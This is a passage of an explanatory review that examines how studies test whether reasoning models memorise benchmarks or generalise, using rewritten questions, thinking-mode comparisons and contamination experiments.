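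If the solvers in the last step do equally well on both sets, the variants are probably no harder. If they do worse, their drop gives an estimate of the extra difficulty. Suppose their accuracy falls from 70% to 66%, which multiplies their odds of answering correctly by 0.83. The same change in odds would lower a model's accuracy from 90% on the originals to about 88% on the variants. If that model actually scores 80% on the variants, about 8 of the 10 points it lost need another explanation.

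## Isolating the effect of reasoning

Even on sound variants, a reasoning model can have a smaller gap than a non-reasoning model because of differences other than reasoning. ThinkBench, for example, tests o3-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, which different companies built from different base models and training data.

Any of these differences could affect the gap. A larger or better-trained base model may solve more variants with or without long reasoning. A newer model has had more opportunity to train on the original questions, and perhaps on published variants of them. Developers also generate rewritten problems as training data, so a model may have been trained on the same kind of change that a test makes. Reasoning models write longer answers, so they are more likely to hit a token limit. If one model runs at a temperature of 0 and another at 1, chance affects their scores to different degrees.

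DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a better pair because they share a base model, and so have the same size and pretraining. But R1's reasoning training may have included old competition questions or close copies, and R1 also writes much longer answers. If R1 had a smaller gap between original and rewritten questions, either could be the reason. In ThinkBench, the two models lost almost the same number of points on the older AIME questions, so there may be little difference between their gaps to explain.

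### Turning thinking on and off

Researchers can isolate the effect of reasoning more cleanly by testing one model with its thinking mode on and off. They give it the original and rewritten questions in both modes and run each of the four combinations several times. This keeps the base model, size, training date and training data the same. The temperature and answer format should also stay the same, and the token limit should be high enough for the longest answers.

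With a for accuracy on the originals and a′ for accuracy on the variants, the quantity of interest is the gap with thinking minus the gap without it:

$$\Delta = (a'_{\text{on}} - a_{\text{on}}) - (a'_{\text{off}} - a_{\text{off}}).$$

If thinking makes a model more robust, Δ is positive. In the following example it is zero:

| Thinking | Originals | Variants | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 70% | 62% | −8 |
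| On | 88% | 80% | −8 |

Thinking raises scores on both the original questions and the variants by 18 points, leaving the gap unchanged. The model is better at both sets of questions but no more robust, which the variant scores alone would not show.

The choice of scale matters here too. In the example, thinking shrinks the relative gap from −11% to −9% but lowers the odds ratio from 0.70 to 0.55, which would mean the model became less robust. The scales can disagree like this whenever thinking changes the score on the original questions. Researchers need the interaction test to tell whether Δ differs from zero by more than chance.

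Turning thinking on and off measures the effect of writing out long reasoning in a model that has already had reasoning training. This comparison leaves out the effect of the training itself, which may also improve the model's answers with thinking off.

### Typos and other noise

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) tested eight models on questions with 15 kinds of small change, from typos to paraphrases. It also examined whether reasoning helps one of them, Claude Opus 4.5. This experiment used chain-of-thought prompting instead of the thinking mode, so it differs slightly from the on/off design. The questions came from six multiple-choice benchmarks, and the noise consisted of typos, missing common words such as "of", and extra spaces.

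| Claude Opus 4.5 | Originals (%) | With noise (%) | Gap (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without chain of thought | 92.00 | 89.21 | −2.79 | 0.72 |
| With chain of thought | 93.02 | 90.64 | −2.38 | 0.73 |

Chain-of-thought prompting reduced the loss by 0.41 percentage points. With almost 250,000 answers, even this small interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.005). But Romanou and colleagues tested the interaction in percentage points, and the two odds ratios are nearly equal. The prompt made Claude slightly more accurate, and that alone may explain the smaller loss.

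The researchers also asked when reasoning helps. They had GPT-5 rate the quality of Claude's reasoning from 0 to 100. Noise lowered the rating by about 2 points from an average of 89, and correct answers tended to have higher ratings. They conclude that reasoning protects a model mainly when the noise has not damaged the reasoning. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. GPT-5 could see the correct answer while it rated the reasoning, so it may have marked down reasoning that was leading to a different answer. Difficult questions could also cause both worse reasoning and more errors, with or without noise.

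*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) used an actual reasoning setting and found the opposite effect. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 with no reasoning effort and with high effort on 1,000 questions each from GSM8K and three benchmarks of reading comprehension and common sense. In a tenth of the words, they either replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("expkains") or swapped two adjacent letters ("meltde").

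| GPT-5.4 | No typos (%) | Wrong key (%) | Swapped letters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 (−9.3) | 85.8 (−5.0) |
| High reasoning effort | 90.5 | 75.8 (−14.7) | 81.8 (−8.7) |

In this experiment, Δ is −5.4 points for wrong keys and −3.7 points for swapped letters. Since the two settings had almost the same accuracy on clean text, reasoning made GPT-5.4 less robust on every scale. Zhu and colleagues repeated their experiments with three random selections of questions and typos, and the results typically varied by less than a point, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

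Some of the variants may be faulty. Zhu and colleagues trace most of the failures on GSM8K to numbers, and a typo that turns 12 into 21 would change the correct answer. Romanou and colleagues avoided this problem by protecting equations and other mathematical expressions from typos. But faulty variants would lower GPT-5.4's scores with reasoning on or off, so they would not easily explain why it lost more with reasoning on.

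Zhu and colleagues argue that typos in general cause errors by breaking familiar words into unusual tokens, which then receive too much of the model's *attention*, the weighting that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next. Filler words such as "um" also lengthen a question but leave its other tokens intact, and they hardly affected accuracy. The researchers measured attention only in open models, so they could not examine what went wrong in GPT-5.4. The model may have misread a word early on and then built a long chain of reasoning on the mistake.

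### New settings, tables and diagrams

*ReTRE* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *RIDE*'s, rewrites 306 problems from the MATH benchmark in four ways. A *near* change of subject moves the problem to another scientific or technical field, and a *far* one moves it to a field such as economics or law. A near change of format puts information into a table, and a far one puts it into a diagram. For example, one original problem is to find what power of 4 equals 8. In a near change of subject, a system's capacity grows by a factor of 4 in each of x iterations and must reach 8 units. Both answers are 3/2.

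As in ThinkBench, language models rewrote and checked the problems. People then reviewed the variants of 50 problems and judged 96% to 100% of the reference answers correct, depending on the kind of variant. Two of the tested models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, answered with thinking on and off. The table gives their accuracy on the originals and their gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Originals (%) | Near subject | Far subject | Table | Diagram | Average gap |
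|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, off | 91.2 | −10.6 | −12.2 | −3.0 | −5.9 | −7.9 |
| Haiku 4.5, on | 93.5 | −7.6 | −11.9 | −1.7 | −4.0 | −6.3 |
| Flash-Lite, off | 85.6 | −7.3 | −10.2 | +4.6 | −0.3 | −3.3 |
| Flash-Lite, on | 89.5 | −6.9 | −13.4 | −1.9 | −6.8 | −7.3 |

Li and colleagues write that thinking makes models more robust, citing a 3.6-point rise in Haiku's average accuracy, which includes the original questions. Thinking raised Haiku's accuracy by 2.3 points on the originals and 3.9 points on the variants, so the gap between them shrank by only 1.6 points. Most of the 3.6-point rise therefore reflects a general improvement in accuracy. The 1.6-point change in the gap is about five questions in each set of 306, from a single run, and Haiku's odds ratio was almost the same with thinking (0.47) as without (0.48).

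The results for Flash-Lite contradict the claim. Thinking raised its score on the originals by 3.9 points but left its average score on the variants at about 82.3%, so the gap more than doubled. It did worse on both tables and diagrams with thinking on than off. On 103 science questions from GPQA, thinking widened both models' average gaps, from −0.3 to −2.7 points for Haiku and from +1.5 to −6.8 for Flash-Lite.

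Li and colleagues also tested four sizes of one non-reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-Instruct. The average gap was −11.5 points for the version with 2 billion parameters, −5.4 for 4 billion, −10.6 for 8 billion and −7.8 for 235 billion. The gap thus varied by as much as 6.1 points within a single non-reasoning family. A difference of that size between a reasoning model and an unrelated non-reasoning model would be weak evidence that reasoning was the cause.

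### Stories about what people believe

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The question is where Sally will look when she returns. This story probably appears many times in models' training data, so altered versions are useful.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn gave several models standard psychological tests and 14 newly written questions. The new questions followed the same principles as some small changes to familiar stories that had made GPT-3 answer incorrectly in 2023. Claude was the only model whose thinking they could turn off completely. It got perfect scores on the Sally-Anne stories with thinking on or off. On the new questions, it got full marks for ten with thinking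 on and four with thinking off. Counting half marks, it scored 71% with thinking on and 50% with thinking off.

In one of the new stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it replied "You're right to question this!" and changed its answer to toys. De Haan and colleagues argue that Claude could already solve such problems and that thinking made it do so more reliably. They cite Yue and colleagues, who reported that reinforcement learning makes a model better at producing solutions its base model could already reach, without adding new reasoning abilities.

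The experiment is too small to isolate the effect of reasoning. The 14 questions come from only seven types of story, and the new stories are not matched to particular originals. The researchers also graded the two modes differently. With thinking on, they used Claude's summary of its reasoning as its explanation, and with thinking off, they asked a follow-up question. Claude could earn half marks by correcting its answer after that question, which probably favoured the mode without thinking. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how large the effect of reasoning is, and that Claude with thinking off is not the same as its base model.

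Claude failed four of the 14 questions both with and without thinking. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is away. Adu should see the flower as soon as he returns, but Claude, with thinking on, called this a classic false-belief task and answered that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the question requires picturing the scene. Claude may also have reverted to a familiar problem, as Jang and colleagues found models doing in mathematics.

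This second explanation fits some benchmark results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from an earlier study. The results are for reworded stories in which a character's belief is either true or false. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini from low to high increased its accuracy on false beliefs from 62.5% to 99.5% but reduced its accuracy on true ones from 65.5% to 28.5%, leaving its average at 64.0%. With more reasoning, o3-mini seems to have treated most stories as the well-known false-belief test. For the larger o1, more effort instead increased accuracy on true beliefs from 37% to 49%.

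*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy on three theory-of-mind benchmarks without rewriting the questions. Thinking raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in three of six comparisons and lowered it in the other three. On HiToM, which tests up to four levels of belief about other people's beliefs, Qwen3-8B fell from 55.8% to 48.1% with thinking, while Qwen3-32B rose from 58.6% to 68.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at the lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at the highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning is harmful on complex theory-of-mind tasks.

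A token limit may have caused much of the harm. The researchers limited answers to 2,048 tokens where they could. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 to 2,500 tokens of English, so many of these answers may have been unfinished. In a separate test, the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after at most 1,500 tokens and made it answer, which raised its score to 70.6%. They take this as evidence for moderate reasoning, but the score would also rise if the model had previously run out of tokens before it could answer.

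*Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind* (Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues, 2026) also reports mixed effects from chain-of-thought prompting, which improved accuracy overall on altered false-belief tasks but lowered it for some kinds of change.

### The effect of training

Researchers can study the effect of reasoning training by training copies of one model in different ways. Li and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on the MATH problems themselves. They trained one by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates given solutions, and the other by a form of reinforcement learning similar to the one DeepSeek used for R1.

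| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Originals (%) | Average of variants (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 77.5 | 66.9 | −10.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100.0 | 48.5 | −51.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.3 | 76.3 | −9.0 |

The copy trained to imitate solutions memorised the originals and got much worse at the variants. The copy trained with reinforcement learning improved by about 8 or 9 points on both, so its gap hardly changed, even though it had also trained on the test questions. The imitation copy's perfect score on the originals suggests that its fine-tuning was long, and a shorter run might have done less damage. Still, the type of training affected the gap far more than turning thinking on or off did for Haiku or Flash-Lite.

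Reinforcement learning doesn't always transfer so well. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that improved dramatically on the theory-of-mind benchmarks it trained on but not on others. The copy trained on simpler questions did best on an unfamiliar, more complex test, so the researchers suspected that it had learned patterns in the data instead of how to reason about beliefs.

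Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, separated the effect of written reasoning from that of reinforcement learning. They first looked for theory-of-mind datasets without shortcuts, because models could reach up to 99% accuracy on some tasks by exploiting accidental patterns. They then used reinforcement learning to train models with and without explicit reasoning. The models that wrote out their reasoning were 7% more accurate on average, so the written steps seem to help beyond the training itself. This result does not show whether these models would also lose less accuracy on rewritten questions.

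### Why thinking might help

A model that thinks before answering can restate the problem in simpler terms, check its steps, or try several approaches within one answer. Any of these could make it more robust to rewritten questions, but they lead to different predictions.

If reasoning helps by restating the question, a model with thinking off should do as well as one with thinking on once it receives a clear restatement. De Haan and colleagues saw Claude list the facts of a story and who knew what before it answered, which is consistent with this explanation. Zhu and colleagues tried a similar remedy for typos, repairing the text with spell-checkers, the tested models themselves and stronger models, but none of these methods consistently restored accuracy. This result may not carry over to other variants, because a typo can destroy information that no restatement will recover, while a new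 story leaves all of it in place. A more informative test would restate questions that have new scenarios and compare the gaps again.

Checking should help most when a model knows the method but makes a slip. Claude's correction about the shoe box shows that a second look can be enough to fix an error, although the question "Why?" may have hinted that something was wrong. Researchers can test the effect of checking by stopping the reasoning at the first complete solution, before the model has checked it, and asking for an answer. If checking makes a model more robust, the gap in accuracy between original and rewritten questions should widen. Gong and colleagues' experiment with shorter thinking resembles this test, but the token limit makes its result hard to interpret.

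Trying several approaches can shrink or widen the gap, depending on how difficult the questions are. Suppose a model makes 25 independent attempts at a question and gives the answer that most of them agree on. The table shows how often more than half of the attempts are correct.

| | One attempt: original → variant | Majority of 25: original → variant |
|---|---|---|
| Easier question | 80% → 70% (−10 points) | 99.96% → 98.3% (−1.7 points) |
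| Harder question | 60% → 45% (−15 points) | 84.6% → 30.6% (−54 points) |

Extra attempts nearly eliminate the gap between original and rewritten questions when a clear majority of attempts are correct on both versions, but make it much larger when rewriting pushes the correct share below half. Real models would follow this pattern less closely because the attempts within one chain of reasoning are not independent. But the same effect could help explain why reasoning seems to improve robustness on some benchmarks and not others.

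Extra computation can also benefit a non-reasoning model. In ThinkBench, allowing Qwen2.5-Math-7B 256 attempts per question raised its scores but did not make it noticeably more robust. The test did not include a reasoning model built on the same base, so it cannot show whether equal computation would eliminate the difference between the two kinds of model. In Gong and colleagues' study, chain-of-thought prompting raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on HiToM from 66.5% to 72.3%, well above DeepSeek-R1's 54.9%. But the token limit may have lowered R1's score, and the comparison measures accuracy only on unchanged questions.

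A direct test would count the tokens that a model uses with thinking on, then give the same model that many tokens with thinking off, divided among separate attempts. If the majority answers had the same gap as the answers with thinking, extra computation would be enough to explain it. Kim, Evans and Lai (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models improve by simulating a debate between different perspectives, and that longer computation alone does not explain their gains. Separate attempts cannot respond to one another, so they would not reproduce such a debate, which is a reason to expect a different gap. The argument is about accuracy, and this test would show whether it also holds for the gap.

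## What a gap says about memorisation and generalisation

A lower score on rewritten questions does not by itself show that a model memorised the originals, even if the variants are sound and the difference is too large to be chance. Nor do equal scores on both versions show by themselves that a model generalises.

### From a gap to memorisation

Several things besides a remembered answer can lower a model's score on variants. They lead to different predictions, which researchers can test:

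| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model remembers the answer | It repeats the old answer when the numbers change, and has no gap on questions written after its training |
| It remembers the solution | It follows the old steps even after an edit that makes them useless |
| It has a method that sometimes fails | It gains some questions as well as losing others, including on questions it has never seen |
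| The variants are harder or faulty | Solvers who have never seen the originals lose about as much |
| Chance | The gap shrinks towards zero with more runs and more questions |

A model can solve an original question and fail its rewritten version without having memorised anything. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often rewriting changes a model's results when there is no sign that the model has seen the benchmark before. They used ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters that had passed three contamination tests on five benchmarks. Replacing some words with synonyms changed the result, from right to wrong or the reverse, for 13.6% of GSM8K questions. A combination of six changes to the questions and options did so for 31.4% of MMLU questions. The contamination tests may have missed some exposure, though, since GSM8K had been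 public for over three years.

Measuring memory separately and testing whether it predicts the errors gives more convincing evidence. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 popular riddles in *The Riddle Riddle*. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the originals but only 50.7% of the altered riddles. A group of 100 people solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones. Since people found the altered riddles easier, extra difficulty is unlikely to explain the models' errors.

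The researchers measured memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76). This is what one would expect if remembering the original answer interfered with solving the altered riddle.

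Memory of particular riddles may explain only part of the drop. About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick, which a model could do simply because questions in this style usually have one. All nine models answered without a thinking mode, so the study can't show whether longer reasoning would help.

### The date argument

Huang and colleagues took ThinkBench's larger gaps on AIME-500 than on AIME 2024 as a sign that AIME-500's older questions had leaked. Their published averages exaggerate the difference because the two exams' averages cover different models. Four of the 16 models solved none of the AIME 2024 originals, so they have no relative gap on that exam. The other twelve average −19.8% on AIME-500, compared with −24.9% for all 16, which reduces the difference between the two exams from 13 percentage points to 8.

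The argument depends on a difference between two gaps,

$$D = (a'_{\text{old}} - a_{\text{old}}) - (a'_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{new}}),$$

where a and a′ are again accuracy on the originals and the variants. If the old questions leaked and the new ones did not, D should be negative. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Released | AIME-500 | AIME 2024 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
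| o1-preview (reasoning) | September 2024 | −8.3 | −1.6 | −6.7 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | September 2024 | −11.1 | +3.3 | −14.4 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | January 2025 | −8.8 | −5.0 | −3.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | January 2025 | −9.2 | −5.0 | −4.2 |
| s1.1-32B (reasoning) | February 2025 | −17.8 | −1.6 | −16.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | −8.1 | −3.3 | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | −9.9 | −3.4 | −6.5 |

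D is negative for all seven models. The choice of scale doesn't matter here, because the effect is also larger on AIME-500 for each model when measured by relative gaps or odds ratios. Leakage is only one possible reason for this difference.

The argument assumes that rewriting made both sets harder by the same amount. Students checked the variants only for AIME 2024. If 5% of the AIME-500 variants had wrong reference answers, that alone would lower DeepSeek-R1's score on them by about 4.6 points, more than its whole D. The similar median scores of human contestants don't show that rewriting affected both sets equally, because nobody gave contestants the rewritten questions. The medians also come from different groups of students, who may not have been equally strong.

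The sample is also small. If a tenth of the pairs were discordant, the gap for a single set of variants would have a standard error of 1.4 points on 500 questions but 5.8 points on 30. Most values of D in the table are too small to distinguish from this much noise. Averaging over models reduces the noise only a little, because they all answered the same 30 questions.

Huang and colleagues state that o1's training data ended in 2023, before the 2024 exam. But AIME 2024 had been public for about a year when o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and s1.1-32B came out, and Balunovic and colleagues found signs that many models had trained on it. For these three models, both exams may have leaked. The older questions could still have had more influence, because they had been online longer and probably in more copies. If leakage were the main cause, one might expect a smaller D for the newer models. D is smaller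 for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but s1.1-32B has the largest D of all, though its AIME 2024 score is doubtful.

A better test would use a model with a known training cut-off and measure the gap separately for many exam years, with checked variants of each year's questions. Leakage should make the gap change suddenly at the cut-off date, whereas general sensitivity to wording should not.

### From no gap to generalisation

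A model may score equally well on originals and variants because it trained on both, or on other questions from the same templates. That could be why Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved every version of the puzzle about Alice's siblings but failed some versions of a similar unpublished puzzle.

A light rewrite may also leave enough of the original for the model to recall the answer. Sun and colleagues tested this by deliberately contaminating their ten models. In the more intensive version, they trained each model on the benchmark alone, going through it three times. They then tried 20 ways of rewriting the questions and calculated two scores for each:

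- *Fidelity* is the share of questions on which the uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after rewriting.
- *Contamination resistance* is the share of rewritten questions on which the model gets the same result before and after training on the originals.

A good rewrite should score high on both fidelity and resistance. If fidelity is low, the rewrite may be testing something different from the original question, and if resistance is low, the model still benefits from having seen the original.

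The clearest results are for RepliQA, a set of questions about invented subjects. Models had little besides memory to help them answer, so a changed result after training is probably due to recall. The table gives the share of results that changed, which is 1 minus the resistance.

| Change to the RepliQA questions | Results changed by training on the originals |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| Translated into Chinese and back into English | 40.3% |
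| Typos | 33.4% |
| Synonyms | 31.2% |
| Added context | 26.1% |
| Translated into French | 5.2% |
| Translated into Chinese | 4.1% |

Replacing words with synonyms removed less than a quarter of the effect, and translating the questions into another language and back removed none. A study that used such variants could therefore find only a small gap even in a model that had memorised the whole benchmark. Translating the questions into another language without translating them back worked much better on this benchmark, but on the others it lowered fidelity without reliably improving resistance.

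On GSM8K, between 23% and 27% of results changed, whichever rewrite was used. The models may have recalled the originals despite the rewrites, or the training may have changed how they do arithmetic in general, and the measure can't distinguish between these explanations. Writing new questions on the same topics gave high resistance on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. But the uncontaminated models' results on the new questions differed from their results on the originals about a quarter of the time. For example, one original is about what hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide produce, and its replacement is about how this reaction compares with other neutralisations. None of the 20 methods scored well on both measures, and none had significantly higher resistance on all five benchmarks than leaving the questions unchanged.

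Even when recall is impossible, a model may know how to solve one type of problem and little else. Nwadike and colleagues place *comprehension* between memorisation and reasoning, and define it as learned associations that survive paraphrasing and small changes but don't require a search through intermediate steps. In one of their examples, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include "populated areas" and "the desert". A model can choose correctly because "people" and "populated" go together, and would probably still do so if Sammy were renamed Maria. On this view, a good score on paraphrases is evidence against memorisation but little evidence of reasoning. To test whether a model can do more than apply a familiar method, researchers need problems of a different type or edits that make the method fail, such as the hard edits in MATH-Perturb.

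### Training models on known puzzles

Researchers usually don't know what a model saw in training, so some control this themselves. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024), Xie, Huang and colleagues generated puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Zoe says "Owen is a knave" and Owen says "We are both knights". If Zoe were lying, Owen would be a knight and his statement would be true, so Zoe would be a knight too, which is a contradiction. Zoe is therefore the knight and Owen the knave. If Owen instead says "Exactly one of us is a knight", the answer is reversed. A program can make such edits and work out the new answers.

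The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, from two to eight characters. Their measure of memorisation, *LiMem*, is

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{Acc} \times (1 - \text{CR}),$$

where Acc is the share of puzzles the model solves and CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of those that it still solves after an edit. LiMem is therefore the share of all puzzles that the model solves in the original version but not reliably in the edited one. If it solves 90 of 100 puzzles and 40 of these remain correct after an edit, LiMem is 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5.

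On the training puzzles with eight characters, LiMem reached about 0.5. It was higher when an edit changed a statement than when it changed only the wording, so answer-preserving variants would have revealed less memorisation. Yet the models also got better at puzzles they had never seen. After training on 10,000 eight-character puzzles with answers but no working, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new puzzles of that size, up from almost none, and about 90% of new puzzles with four or five characters.

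Memorisation and generalisation can both rise as a model solves more puzzles. Suppose that early in training a model solves 40% of the puzzles and still solves a fifth of those after they are edited. It solves 8% of the puzzles in both versions and 32% only in the original, so LiMem is 0.32. Later it solves 96% of the puzzles, and half of those after editing. Both LiMem and the share solved in both versions have risen to 0.48. Xie and colleagues observed this pattern in Llama 3 8B. As training went on, LiMem increased, while the model failed the edited version of a smaller share of the puzzles it solved.

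They also found evidence that the models had learned more than answers. A simple classifier using the trained Llama models' internal states could identify almost perfectly whether a statement about a puzzle was true. It did much worse with the untrained model's states. In another experiment, Llama 3 8B improved on new puzzles even though every training answer mislabelled at least one character. It couldn't have done this by repeating what it had seen, and may have learned from the correctly labelled characters. GPT-4o mini did not improve when all the training answers for five-character puzzles were wrong, but it did when no more than half were.

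LiMem does not measure memorisation directly, because a model can also solve a new puzzle and fail an edited version if its method is unreliable. Better evidence of memorisation is that LiMem was generally higher on the training puzzles than on new ones. When the researchers reversed the roles, making knights lie and knaves tell the truth, accuracy fell almost to zero and LiMem for Llama 3 8B reached about 0.8. The researchers suggest that the model associates knights with honesty, which is a different problem from remembering a particular puzzle.

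Recall and reasoning can occur in the same answer. Du, Mondorf and colleagues trained models on additions and two-step questions about relationships, some of them paired with wrong answers (*Reason to Rote*). When a model reproduced a memorised wrong answer, it still computed the intermediate results. A wrong answer from memory therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a method for solving the problem.

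### Contamination that reasoning training can hide

If a gap is poor evidence of contamination, one alternative is to look for traces of it in the model. Many detection methods do this by checking whether some benchmark questions or solutions are unusually predictable to the model. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on models they had contaminated themselves.

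They first trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate solutions written by a reasoning model. The training data for one copy included half the questions from six benchmarks, including GPQA, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. They then trained both copies with reinforcement learning on other questions. The table shows average accuracy across the six benchmarks.

| Training data for imitation | After imitation (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
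|---|---|---|
| No benchmark questions | 38.4 | 40.5 |
| Benchmark questions included | 47.2 | 45.6 |
| Advantage from contamination | 8.8 points | 5.0 points |

More than half the advantage remained, but the contamination became harder to detect. One standard method scores each question based on how predictable the response is to the model that wrote it. Before reinforcement learning, a randomly chosen training question scored higher than an unseen one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This fell to 61% after reinforcement learning, and close to 50% with longer training. The researchers traced most of the effect to *clipping*, a common technique that limits how much one update can change the model. Without clipping, reinforcement learning hardly made detection worse.

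Wang and colleagues also contaminated models that could already reason. The score of a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output rose from 59.8% to 69.2%, yet almost all the detection methods did little better than guessing. The model's confidence had risen about as much on the unseen half of each benchmark as on the half it had trained on. They suggest that reasoning models absorb the knowledge and methods in the solutions instead of memorising the exact steps.

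If Wang and colleagues are right, a contaminated reasoning model could do well on rewritten questions, so a small gap would be weaker evidence of clean training for a reasoning model than for a non-reasoning one. They consider minor changes to a benchmark inadequate for this reason. But they measured confidence, not accuracy, on the unseen questions and did not test rewritten ones, so the size of the gap in such a model is still unknown.

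### o1 on well-known and less accessible problems

*OpenAI-o1 AB Testing* (Li, Luo and Pan, 2024), an early study of o1, compared o1-mini's results on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which are easy to find online, with its results on problems from the training camp for China's national team, which are meant to be about as hard but are less accessible. If o1-mini relied on memory, it should have done better on the IMO problems. The study found no such gap and took this as evidence that the model did not rely on memory.

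The researchers collected 60 problems from each source, leaving out proof problems, and counted a correct final answer as a success. "Search" problems involve finding all numbers or functions that meet a condition, and "solve" problems involve solving an equation or finding an optimum.

| Type | IMO | Chinese training camp |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 16 of 23 (69.6%) | 19 of 27 (70.4%) |
| Solve | 3 of 14 (21.4%) | 5 of 23 (21.7%) |
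| Total | 19 of 37 (51.4%) | 24 of 50 (48.0%) |

The small difference in the totals comes from the mix of problems. o1-mini did very slightly better on the Chinese problems of both types, but the IMO set has a larger share of search problems, the type it did better on.

Li and colleagues conclude that o1-mini relies on reasoning, and they report a t-statistic of 0.03 for the difference between the totals. However, their formula divides the difference by

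$$\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} + \sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

and leaves out the number of problems. With this formula, the result could reach the usual threshold of 1.96 only if o1-mini solved about 95% of one set and 5% of the other. The standard formula gives 0.31, which is not significant either. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 18 points worse to 25 points better on the IMO problems, so the study cannot rule out a large benefit from memory.

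The two sets are also unpaired, and only the researchers' judgement supports the claim that they are equally hard. The researchers didn't test a non-reasoning model on the same problems. The 39.97% in their table for GPT-4o is its overall accuracy on a different benchmark.

Li and colleagues also read o1-mini's solutions, which are more informative than the totals. One problem asks for all positive integers a, b and c for which ab − c, bc − a and ca − b are powers of 2. o1-mini tried various powers, solved the resulting equations and found every solution, but did not prove that there were no others, as the olympiad requires. This approach still differs from recalling a published solution.

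### Changing the words or changing a number

Testing a model on variants of a question that keep its answer and variants that change it can help separate recall from calculation. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (January 2026) used both kinds in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They tested three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages.

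They wanted to know why these models sometimes answer correctly without writing any reasoning. For each model and language, they chose the questions that the model had solved this way at least once in ten attempts. They then paraphrased each question or changed one of its numbers, and tested the models with and without written reasoning. The table gives the results for the English questions, again with ten attempts per question.

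| Model | Number changed: old answer, no reasoning | Number changed: old answer, with reasoning | Paraphrase: correct, no reasoning | Paraphrase: correct, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 14B | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| 32B | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

With written reasoning, all three models gave the old answer less often and solved nearly all the paraphrases. The old answer also became less common in the other ten languages. In Japanese, for example, the largest model's rate of old answers fell from 47% to 26%. Since each model is compared with itself, this is fairly direct evidence that writing out the steps reduces reliance on a remembered answer.

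The rates of old answers overstate memorisation because about 10% of the number changes left the correct answer the same. If the largest model solved all of those questions, roughly 22% of its old answers without reasoning and 10% with reasoning would remain unexplained. Calculation errors could have produced some of these.

The paraphrase scores without reasoning are hard to interpret because of how the researchers chose the questions. A model may have solved a question once in ten attempts by luck and then failed it on the next ten, even with the same wording, so a score of 81% doesn't show that paraphrasing caused a 19-point drop. Running the original questions again would give a fair baseline.

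Liu and colleagues conclude that the models partly memorise but largely recompute their answers. The questions with changed numbers support this better than the paraphrased ones, because Sun and colleagues showed that a model can still recall a memorised answer when the question is reworded. All three models are also fairly small, and GSM8K problems are easy enough to solve with little written work. On AIME questions, the models rarely reached the right answer before they had written it down.

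### What counts as "genuine" reasoning

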